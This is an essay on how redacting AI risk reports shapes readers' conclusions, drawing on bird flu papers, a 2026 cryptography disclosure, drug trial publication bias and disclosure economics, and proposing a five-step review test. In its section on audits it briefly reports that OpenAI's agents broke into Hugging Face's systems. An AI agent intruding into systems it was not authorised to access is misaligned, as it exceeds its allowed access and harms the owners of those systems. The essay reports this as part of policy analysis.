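The board gave several reasons. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger the public. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. International cooperation on flu also depended on countries sharing information freely. The board had also heard a classified briefing, and the US government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

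Because so much changed at once, the vote doesn't show how much the clearer data on lethality mattered. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had chosen speakers and an agenda that favoured publication. Nor does the reversal show that the board was wrong to be cautious in December, since it could release the details later but could not withdraw them once they were published. It could also have asked the authors to publish the death counts straight away.

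### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use, so they had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

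The companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also left out which algorithms were affected and how much time and computing power an attack would need, but did not say they were withholding this information. In a risk report, leaving out the methods in this way would be a redaction, while leaving out the time and computing power would be an omission.

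They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Anthropic had apparently stopped its AI-powered cryptography research in October at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. This comes from Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. If the story is right, officials may have known of at least some of the findings about two months before the public.

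The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, and the message was confusing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the two messages as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

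Both messages can be true, because a threat that is immediate for a few targets, or widespread but several years away, is not "immediate and widespread". The NSA was also addressing people who must keep information secret for decades. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Switching encryption methods next year protects new messages but not copies that someone has already made.

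Readers could also easily confuse the secret findings with a different discovery. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Someone who thought the NSA's warning was about this attack might have put off moving to the new standards, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) pointed out that this statement seemed to refer only to the published work.

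### Britain's confirmation

The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up some of the confusion. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms in current use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

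Whitehouse's statement is credible because his centre has expert staff and did not make the discovery. But the centre had learned of the finding from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret. His statement is independent evidence only if his staff checked the mathematics themselves instead of relying on the NSA's assessment, and it is unclear from Martin's report whether they did.

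The centre also belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Both agencies break codes as well as protect them, which gives some readers a reason to distrust what they say about the strength of encryption. Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret so it could use them. There is no public evidence that it had. The NSA's advice to operators of classified networks is more persuasive than its press statements, since it would have little reason to rush those operators unnecessarily.

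### What a user could conclude

Most people could learn what they needed from Whitehouse without knowing which algorithm was weak, because all they could do was install updates. He said they should not worry about the security of their bank accounts, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that devices with automatic updates would get the new protection. About 70% of UK internet traffic already had that protection.

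Bitcoin owners had more at stake. They authorise payments with digital signatures based on elliptic curves. They needed to know whether the findings affected those signatures, but the companies did not tell them. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to work out the private keys that control bitcoin wallets.

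Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway. Within hours of the first warning, the owners of four wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' statement on 5 December but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Prices move for many reasons, but investors could reasonably take little comfort from a statement that didn't address the mathematics their coins depend on.

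### What a bank could conclude

Banks already knew they had to move to post-quantum methods and had to decide how much to spend on moving sooner. British authorities gave them mixed signals. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) reported that the central bank had told lenders to switch as soon as possible. But Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported that the existing deadlines had not changed, and Whitehouse's centre still expected organisations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030.

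The most useful information in the joint statement was that Anthropic and OpenAI had brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies knew the details and evidently thought it unwise to wait as long as they had planned. The British centre, which also knew something about the discovery, did not change its timetable. A bank can't tell whether the companies saw a greater danger than the centre did or found it easier to upgrade.

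Soghoian warned that a rushed migration could take important systems offline. The Chinese finance portal 中财网's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026) gave a Boston Consulting Group cost estimate of $625 million to $1.2 billion for UK banks as a whole. It also reported, without giving a source, that HSBC had told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year on cyber defence.

Suppose hurrying would cost a bank an extra £40 million, and a successful attack before it finished would cost it £1 billion. Hurrying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points. "No immediate threat" is consistent with a reduction of one point or of 20, so the bank would also need to know roughly how expensive an attack would be to carry out and how soon that might change.

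### What a security engineer could conclude

Engineers most needed to know which algorithm was affected, because some of their systems could not run the new methods yet and would need a temporary replacement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method in use. But the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Switching from elliptic curves to RSA could buy an engineer time if the newspaper was right, but would not help if RSA was affected too.

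Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also concluded that RSA and a larger curve might do as a stopgap. He inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the NSA attributed the threat to AI companies' discoveries and had not mentioned a leap in quantum computing. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use that word differently from other people.

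The government withheld the name but had to tell operators which algorithms to replace, and experts could guess the name by comparing that list with what they already knew. If Valsorda's guess is correct, an attacker could make it too, so withholding the name now protects less than it did. Engineers, meanwhile, have to act on a guess. They can prepare for the guess being right or wrong by building systems in which they can easily swap one algorithm for another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this ability the real measure of readiness.

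### Confirmation compared with a usable summary

Whitehouse's confirmation was evidence that the finding was real. Suppose a reader thought there was a 60% chance that the AI companies had found a genuine weakness, and expected Britain's centre to confirm 95% of genuine findings and 5% of mistaken ones. The confirmation would raise the reader's estimate to about 97%.

It does much less to show how serious the weakness is. Suppose the same reader thought that a genuine weakness had a 20% chance of leading to a practical attack within five years. The centre would call the finding "new and valid" whether or not such an attack was coming, and it could truthfully say there was no immediate threat as long as any attack was at least a year or two off. The reader's estimate therefore stays at about 20%, and the bank still doesn't know whether to hurry.

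A summary could fill that gap with a number. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long an attacker with a million chips, each completing a billion steps a second, would need if a new method reduced the step count. The reduced step counts are invented, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the findings concern these curves.

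| Steps needed | Time with a million chips |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best public attack) | About 11 million billion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 38 years |
| 2⁶⁰ | About 19 minutes |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in any of the last three rows, so a bank learns little from the word "broken" alone. A bank told that "the best attack we know of needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps" would know it had time to migrate carefully, unless someone improved the attack, but would learn nothing about how the attack works. An agency that had seen the details could then confirm the figure as well as the finding.

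Officials can reasonably object that if the true figure were 2⁶⁰, publishing it would show attackers that the search was worth the effort. If governments published only reassuring figures, everyone would learn to take silence as bad news. They could avoid this by stating how urgently each kind of system needs replacing, without giving the reason. The NSA and the companies came close to this in December, but they left readers to work out the urgency from conflicting deadlines.

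The public may learn even less about future findings. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI research and require US security clearances for sensitive work of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide who sees such results and when. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would remain free to make the same discoveries. If the rules took effect, the NSA might be able to delay even the announcement that a weakness existed, and outsiders would then have no claim to ask another agency to confirm.

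## Evidence on whether partial disclosure changes readers' conclusions

Drug regulators often hold the full results of trials that medical journals report only in part. Researchers can therefore compare the conclusions readers would draw from the journals with those they would draw from the full record, which outsiders can rarely do with an AI risk report. In these comparisons, the missing results usually changed the estimate of how well a drug worked but seldom the conclusion that it worked. Economists and psychologists have separately tested how people respond when they know that someone is withholding information.

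### Antidepressants: the same verdict but a smaller effect

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will measure success, and report the results by those methods. The FDA therefore has a complete record of these trials, which journals lack. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each.

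| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read every article would have found 51 trials, 94% of them reported as positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of the trials it reviewed to be positive. Of the 48 favourable articles, 23% reported a trial that the FDA did not consider a success.

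The 11 articles that disagreed with the FDA presented a favourable result as if it had been the main one, and nine of them left out the disappointing main result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, a later study of 105 depression trials that included these 74, points out that nobody could have detected such switches without the FDA's reviews.

Turner and colleagues then pooled the results. They measured each drug's effect as the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. On this scale 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The overall effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA data, so it was about a third larger in the articles. The articles gave a larger effect for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found a similar pattern,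 with an effect of 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones.

Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat the placebo on the full data. If the missing results had been redactions, they would have met one condition for being harmless, because the estimate stayed on the same side of the threshold, but failed the other, because it moved a long way. Some doctors may set a higher threshold than barely beating placebo, for example when a patient tolerates side effects badly, and the missing trials could change what they prescribe.

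The gap later narrowed. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found an effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data. The difference disappeared when they counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Journals had reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials faithfully, up from 11% for the older drugs. In the time between the two groups of drugs, medical journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials publicly before starting them, and Congress had made registration mandatory by law. The researchers thought these rules had probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

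### Other drugs: changes in both directions

Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, expected to find the same one-sided pattern in other medicines. They started with 24 drugs that the FDA had approved in 2001 and 2002 and that had some unpublished results. For nine of these, including drugs for migraine, psychosis, dementia and high blood pressure, they found a suitable meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several trials). They added the unpublished FDA data and recalculated 42 pooled results, 41 on how well a drug worked and one on harm.

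Adding the unpublished data made the drug look less effective in 19 of the 41 results, made it look more effective in another 19, and made no difference in three. Most changes were modest (the median decrease was 11% and the median increase 13%), but a few were large. In the published data, patients who took eletriptan for a migraine were about eight times as likely as those on a placebo to be free of pain after an hour, but less than five times as likely once the unpublished data were added. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the improvement shrank by 53% on one rating scale and grew by 166% on another.

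Findings of statistical significance were much more stable. Before the unpublished data were added, 34 of the 41 results showed a statistically significant benefit, and all 34 still did afterwards. Four of the other seven became significant in the drug's favour, so the added data changed about one finding in ten.

A reader of the antidepressant literature could have corrected for the bias by lowering every drug's estimated effect somewhat. The same correction would have made about half of Hart's results less accurate. The type of drug may explain part of the difference, since Hart and colleagues also found that unpublished data mostly lowered their estimates for psychiatric drugs. Antidepressant trials fail often, so their sponsors have more bad results to leave out. Sponsors of other drugs presumably leave some results unpublished for more mundane reasons, such as a lack of time.

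The amount of missing data only roughly indicated how much it mattered. When unpublished trials supplied more than half the patients, the median change was 19%, compared with 7% when they supplied less. But the 166% change came from a result in which less than half the data was unpublished. The amount of redacted text in a risk report would probably be an equally unreliable guide to how much the redactions matter.

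Risk reports are about harm, and the medical evidence on harm is thinner. The one harm result in Hart's study showed more harm once the researchers added the missing data. A systematic review by Golder and colleagues found strong evidence that unpublished versions of a study list more adverse events, and a wider range of them, than the published version. They cautioned that they had few examples of the effect on pooled results, and that researchers who find a large discrepancy may be more likely to publish it. There are also counterexamples, such as a comparison cited in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, in which published and unpublished data gave much the same estimate of the risk of indigestion.

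### Oseltamivir: full reports in place of articles

A clinical study report is a long document in which a company describes one trial for regulators. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how a German health institute checked such reports for 12 items a reader needs to evaluate a trial, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. The reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for journal articles.

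The best-known attempt to work from these reports concerns oseltamivir, a flu drug that governments stockpile for pandemics. In 2006, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reported that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the evidence on complications came from ten company trials, only two of them published in journals, and the reviewers later warned that their finding might be unreliable.

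Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used study reports instead of the articles for their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They obtained 107 reports from the manufacturers and the European regulator, covering oseltamivir and a similar drug. Their main analysis of oseltamivir included 20 trials with 9,623 participants.

| Question about treating adults with oseltamivir | Answer from the full reports |
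|---|---|
| Do symptoms ease sooner? | Yes, after 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Do fewer patients go to hospital? | No significant effect |
| Do fewer get pneumonia? | One fewer per 100 when patients reported it themselves; no significant effect in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form |
| Does the drug make patients vomit? | Yes, about one extra patient in every 22 |

Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials did not settle whether oseltamivir prevents complications, because none of the trials had defined pneumonia or any other complication. A reader of the earlier review would have thought that the drug did prevent complications, but after reading the new one would have thought that nobody knew.

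A missing definition is a detail of method that a company might easily cut from a short public version. The reviewers had also become stricter about evidence since 2006, so the full reports may not explain the whole change. Their finding on hospital admissions has held up fairly well. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 meta-analysis with about 3,400 more patients than earlier ones, again found little or no effect, although the industry-sponsored trials did suggest a benefit.

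A company can also hurt itself by leaving out details of its methods. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared study reports averaging 181 pages with journal articles averaging 13 pages on the same painkiller trials. The reports showed that the researchers had run the trials well. The articles omitted so much about the methods that reviewers had rated the trials as more open to bias than they were. An AI developer that redacts how it ran a sound safety test may likewise lead readers to think the test was weak.

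### Why drug trials are an easier case than AI risk

The stable verdicts in these studies offer limited reassurance about AI risk reports, because Turner and Hart studied only drugs that the FDA had already approved after reading the full data. Both samples therefore excluded any drug that looked good in the journals but failed on the full record. No regulator screens AI models this way before their developers publish risk reports, so those reports could include cases where the hidden evidence would reverse the verdict.

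Drug researchers usually have several similar trials of the same drug, so if some are missing, the rest still give a fair idea of the drug's effect. But a claim in a risk report may depend on a single piece of evidence, like the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's claim about automated research. Redacting one item can remove most of the support for a claim or hide the only result that contradicts it.

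In another respect, the drug studies may make redaction look worse than it is, because the missing antidepressant trials were left out without any mark. Suppose readers had known that 27% of the patients were in unpublished trials, and had pessimistically assumed that the drugs did nothing for them. They would have multiplied the journals' effect of 0.41 by 73% and got 0.30, very close to the FDA's 0.31. The match would have involved a little luck, because ignoring the small effect in the unpublished trials offset the journals' exaggeration of the published ones. Still, a mark that gives the size of a gap lets a sceptical reader attempt a correction.

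The medical studies also compare only calculations. None of them surveyed doctors about what they had concluded from the journals, and some doctors may already have discounted what they read.

### How the European Medicines Agency rules on redactions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, publishes many of the study reports that companies send it. Under its Policy 0070, a company can propose redactions of commercially confidential text. In its guidance, the EMA asks companies to justify each proposed redaction in a table that identifies the page and section. The agency decides which redactions to accept and sends back its recommendations, the company revises the documents, and the agency publishes the final version. According to ProductLife Group, a consultancy, the policy also covers drugs that the agency rejected and applications that companies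 withdrew.

The agency limits what a company can call confidential. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, reports that details of a development programme or a laboratory test may qualify, but information that readers need to understand how reliable the data are or how safe the product is does not. This limit protects readers' conclusions more directly than the American AI laws do.

Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reported that the European Medicines Agency had rejected most of the proposed redactions of commercial information. In the same article, an official from the drug company Janssen advised companies to keep such information out of their study reports. Strict control of redactions can therefore encourage omissions, unless the regulator also specifies what a report must contain.

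In October 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) why it had deleted certain information from requested documents. The agency replied that it was responsible for deciding on redactions and followed the law and its internal rules, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*.

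This kind of review takes a lot of work. The agency suspended the policy in 2018, and Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* described the procedural changes the agency made before resuming it. The agency now has to publish the redacted reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the drug. For AI risk reports, a wait that long would worsen the delay Brinsa already objected to.

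The agency's rule would also be hard to apply to AI without changes. A regulator following it might have had to publish the compute estimate for Opus 4, which METR found material but thought Anthropic was right to withhold. The problem is greater for a biological weapons test, because its details are far more dangerous than those of a headache pill trial.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose what they know. A seller with good news will announce it, so buyers should assume that a silent seller has bad news. A seller with mediocre news then has a reason to announce it too.

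Suppose five AI companies have each measured the chance that their model is dangerous, and the results are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Readers know these five figures but not which belongs to which company. If no company publishes its result, readers put each at the average, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% look worse than they are, so they publish. The three still silent now average 4%, so the one at 3% publishes. That leaves two with an average of 4.5%, so the one at 4% publishes. Readers can then work out that the one silent company is at 5%.

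The argument relies on several assumptions, which hold to different degrees for AI risk reports.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI risk reports |
|---|---|
| Readers know that the company has the information | Well for a marked redaction, badly for an omission |
| Readers can trust whatever the company discloses | Partly, since they can seldom check it |
| Publishing costs the company nothing | Badly, since it may help competitors or attackers |
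| Readers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, on the experimental evidence |

The result depends heavily on how much publishing is assumed to harm a company. Suppose it does as much damage as looking 1.2 percentage points more dangerous. The company at 1% still publishes, because it ends up at the equivalent of 2.2%, compared with 3% if it stays silent. The other four then average 3.5%, so the company at 2% also publishes and ends up at 3.2%. The remaining three average 4%. The company at 3% would end up at 4.2% if it published, so it stays silent, as do the companies at 4% and 5%. Readers who estimate 4% for all three are reasoning correctly, but they overestimate the risk from the company at 3% and underestimate the risk from the one at 5%. If the damage were equivalent to 2.1 points, no company would publish, and readers would learn nothing from silence.

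So a good reason for secrecy protects companies with bad news as well as companies with a real secret.

### Readers who are too trusting of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

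Senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders with bad news could gain by withholding it, so there was less disclosure than Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

In the example without publication costs, suppose readers assume that every silent company has a risk of 3%, whatever the others do. The companies at 4% and 5% then have no reason to publish. Their true average is 4.5%, so readers underestimate their risk by a third.

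The game is closer to a marked redaction than the drug studies are, because receivers could tell that the sender was withholding something. But senders in the experiment had no dangerous details or trade secrets to protect, so receivers could safely assume the worst. Readers who did the same for every redaction in a risk report would often be unfair to the developer.

The finding that receivers can adjust after repeatedly learning what was withheld is worrying for AI, because readers of risk reports almost never find out. One exception was the private wording of Anthropic's speed-up estimate, which Brinsa printed three months after the public version came out. Readers can't learn much from the absence of a catastrophe either, because one usually won't happen whether the risk is 5% or 1%.

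A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what it means when information is not disclosed. For a risk report, that could mean telling readers how often the developer redacts reassuring results and how often it redacts alarming ones.

The reason given for secrecy also affects how people react. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents read different government justifications for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but accepted it more readily when the talks involved sensitive information than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Readers may therefore be more tolerant of a redaction if the developer labels it "public safety" rather than "commercially sensitive". But the survey measured whether people found secrecy acceptable, and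 a reader who accepts a redaction may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### The extra weight of secret evidence

People who see secret information tend to overrate it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments about US foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants rated government documents higher in quality when the researchers presented them as secret. In the third, participants again judged a document from the National Security Council, which advises the president.

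*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article by two of the researchers, describes the materials for one experiment. Participants read two real 1995 policy papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The government had since released both papers. The text was the same whichever label it carried, so any difference in the ratings must have come from the label.

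Participants in these experiments could read the secret text, unlike the public reader of a redacted report. The results therefore apply most directly to people who see the full version, such as METR's reviewers, Anthropic's 200 employees or members of a parliamentary committee. In the worked example, a reviewer who treated a secret test with a likelihood ratio of 2 as if its ratio were 4 would estimate the risk at 12.9% instead of 6.9%, wrongly putting it above the threshold. Giving too much weight to a reassuring secret test would make the reviewer underestimate the risk. Professional evaluators may be less prone to this mistake than ordinary participants, and people may not respect a company's trade secrets as much as a government's secrets.

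Redaction may affect the public in a less direct way. The researchers also found that people think national security decisions are wiser when officials base them on secret information, even if the information is otherwise identical. A reader might likewise find METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled more convincing because most of the evidence was secret. Some extra trust is reasonable because METR saw more than the public, but secrecy itself doesn't make the evidence stronger.

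Partial disclosure can add to this effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on the effects of unnamed officials revealing selected secrets about the use of military force. It argues that such hints can raise public support because people infer that the policy is succeeding. A developer could benefit similarly by saying that its confidential tests were reassuring without saying how strong they were, because readers might assume a more favourable result than the tests produced.

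## A test for the public version of an AI risk report

Years passed before researchers compared the journals with the FDA's records and learned how much the missing drug trials mattered. An AI developer has both versions of its risk report, so it could test before publication whether they lead readers to different estimates of the risk. Courts, regulators and evaluators already carry out parts of such a test.

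### How the cases compare

The table leaves out California and New York because nobody outside the company routinely compares the two versions there.

| Case | Who judges the public text | Sees both texts? | Standard | If the text fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal trials | The judge | Yes | The defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence | The government discloses more or can lose the charges |
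| UK and Canadian security cases with a gist rule | The judge, after hearing a special advocate | Yes | The person knows enough to answer the allegations | The government discloses more or stops relying on the evidence |
| European drug reports | The European Medicines Agency | Yes | Readers can see how reliable the data are and how safe the product is | The company revises its redactions |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | An advisory board | Yes | The danger of the details against the benefits of publishing them | Nothing binding |
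| Anthropic's policy | An outside reviewer, in some cases | Yes, with legal exceptions | Four questions, including whether a redaction bears on a disagreement | The reviewer can criticise it publicly |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed-up | METR | Yes | Whether the hidden evidence was important to METR's conclusions | METR warns readers |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | An auditor the developer pays | Yes | Whether each redaction was necessary and properly described | A possible fine |

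In all seven cases the person judging the text can see what it leaves out, so access to the omitted material can't explain why some arrangements work better than others. The judge in Pete Seda's case had read the classified material and still approved a slanted summary. The consequences of failure seem to matter more. Prosecutors who risked losing the Libby case kept revising their summaries, whereas a developer that ignores METR's criticism risks little more than bad publicity.

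Nobody in these cases asks readers what they conclude. Judges predict how jurors will respond, METR's researchers report what changed their own minds, and the European Medicines Agency decides what kinds of information companies may call confidential. Even the drug researchers calculated only what a reader should conclude.

### Where the comparison with a court breaks down

A judge who assesses a summary knows what the defendant will argue, so can tell that a general account would be enough for Mallory but not for Fernandez. A risk report has no single argument to protect, because its readers have different questions. A biosecurity official may want to know whether novices can get past a model's filters, while a safety researcher at another company wants to know how the developer ran its tests. The same redaction could leave the official's estimate unchanged but make the report useless to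 the researcher.

A trial also leads to one decision, made by jurors whom the judge can instruct about gaps in the evidence. Members of the public get no instructions, and their thresholds for acting differ. Unlike a defendant, they have no lawyer with a duty to look for faults in the summary, and no judge who can dismiss the case if the summary is inadequate.

A test for risk reports therefore has to name the claims it covers, because no public version could answer every question. It also needs a replacement for dismissal. Without a new law, the best one is probably for the developer to state, beside the affected claim, that readers of the public version cannot assess it. Unlike a trial court, the developer can also publish a passage later, when it is no longer sensitive.

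### A procedure in five steps

The procedure below is new. No institution uses all of it, and nobody has tried it on an AI risk report, but each step has a precedent.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| 1. List the report's claims and the evidence each one depends on | METR's claim-by-claim reviews; US judges' rulings on what a particular defence needed |
| 2. For each withheld item, state its kind, direction, rough strength and reason | The summary of Mallory's CIA career; California's duty to describe a redaction's character and justification |
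| 3. Have a cleared outsider compare the two versions | METR's reviews; special advocates |
| 4. Give the full version to one group of qualified readers and the public version to another, and compare their risk estimates | The comparisons of published and complete drug trial data; the experiments on withheld and secret information |
| 5. If the estimates differ, revise the public text or state that readers cannot assess the claim | The revisions in the Libby case; dismissal under the US Act; METR's table of evidence it could not discuss |

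### Listing claims and labelling gaps

Halden, an invented developer, concludes in its report that its new model, H3, has about a 2% chance of being able to give a small group decisive help with a biological attack. Halden bases this estimate on three claims.

| Claim | Published evidence | Withheld evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 gives novices little help with difficult laboratory steps | A written exam | A laboratory trial | Public safety |
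| H3's filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | The share of test attacks they blocked | The attacks that got through | Public safety |
| H3 is so similar to the older H2 that H2's safe record counts in its favour | H2's incident record | Changes in training and computing power | Trade secret |

Developers do not always make these links clear. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR asked the company to state which evidence was critical, "such that the conclusion would change if this evidence came out different". Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6 listed the claims that had to be true for its assessment to cover future models. METR thought the list was missing the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. An outsider should therefore check the list before anyone redacts the report.

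A redaction label can give almost no information about what was removed. In the contents list of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]". The entry falls between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a reader might guess that the missing appendix concerns security but could not tell which claim it supports.

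A redaction label should also indicate how much the passage matters to the claim, because a category such as "trade secret" describes only the harm to the company. According to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025), sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Anthropic used a similar condition in a risk report, redacting commercial information only where releasing it had no commensurate public benefit. Under either rule, a passage that matters more to readers needs a stronger commercial reason for secrecy.

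Halden's labels give the strength of each withheld item as a range of likelihood ratios:

| Withheld item | Direction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Towards danger | 3 to 6 |
| Attacks that got through | Almost none | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Changes since H2 | Towards danger, because H2's record counts for less | 1.5 to 3 |

Suppose a reader starts with an estimate of 10% and would act at 10% or more. The published evidence has a combined ratio of 1/5, which lowers the estimate to 2.2%. If the withheld items are independent, their combined ratio could be anywhere from 3.6 to 21.6, which would put the final estimate between 7.4% and 32.4%. That range includes 10%, so the reader can't determine from the labels whether to act, even though each label looks informative on its own.

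### The cleared comparison

A cleared reader, who knows the actual results and how much they overlap, can fix this by giving one range for all the withheld evidence. Suppose this reader reports that the results together are six to ten times as likely if H3 is dangerous as if it is not. The public reader's estimate then lies between 11.8% and 18.2%, which is enough to act on. A single range also reveals less about each secret than three separate ranges would. Halden can honestly report 2% from the same evidence because its starting estimate was 1.5%.

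For each claim, the cleared reader should write down an estimate based on the public text alone, then read the full text and record any change. Anthropic asked its internal and external reviewers to comment on a broader question, whether the redactions were appropriate, but an appropriate redaction can still change a reader's mind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, has the company publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair. It also calls for the audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access. These limits can be severe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They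 could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. A reader who saw only an attestation of fairness would probably imagine a more thorough investigation.

Disputes over redactions are likely. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that the overlap between trade secrets and evidence about risk can lead to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending these disagreements to an arbitrator, and later to a body that sets standards for auditors. An arbitrator who could read both the full and public versions would be best placed to judge, but the developer could ignore the ruling unless a law or contract made it binding.

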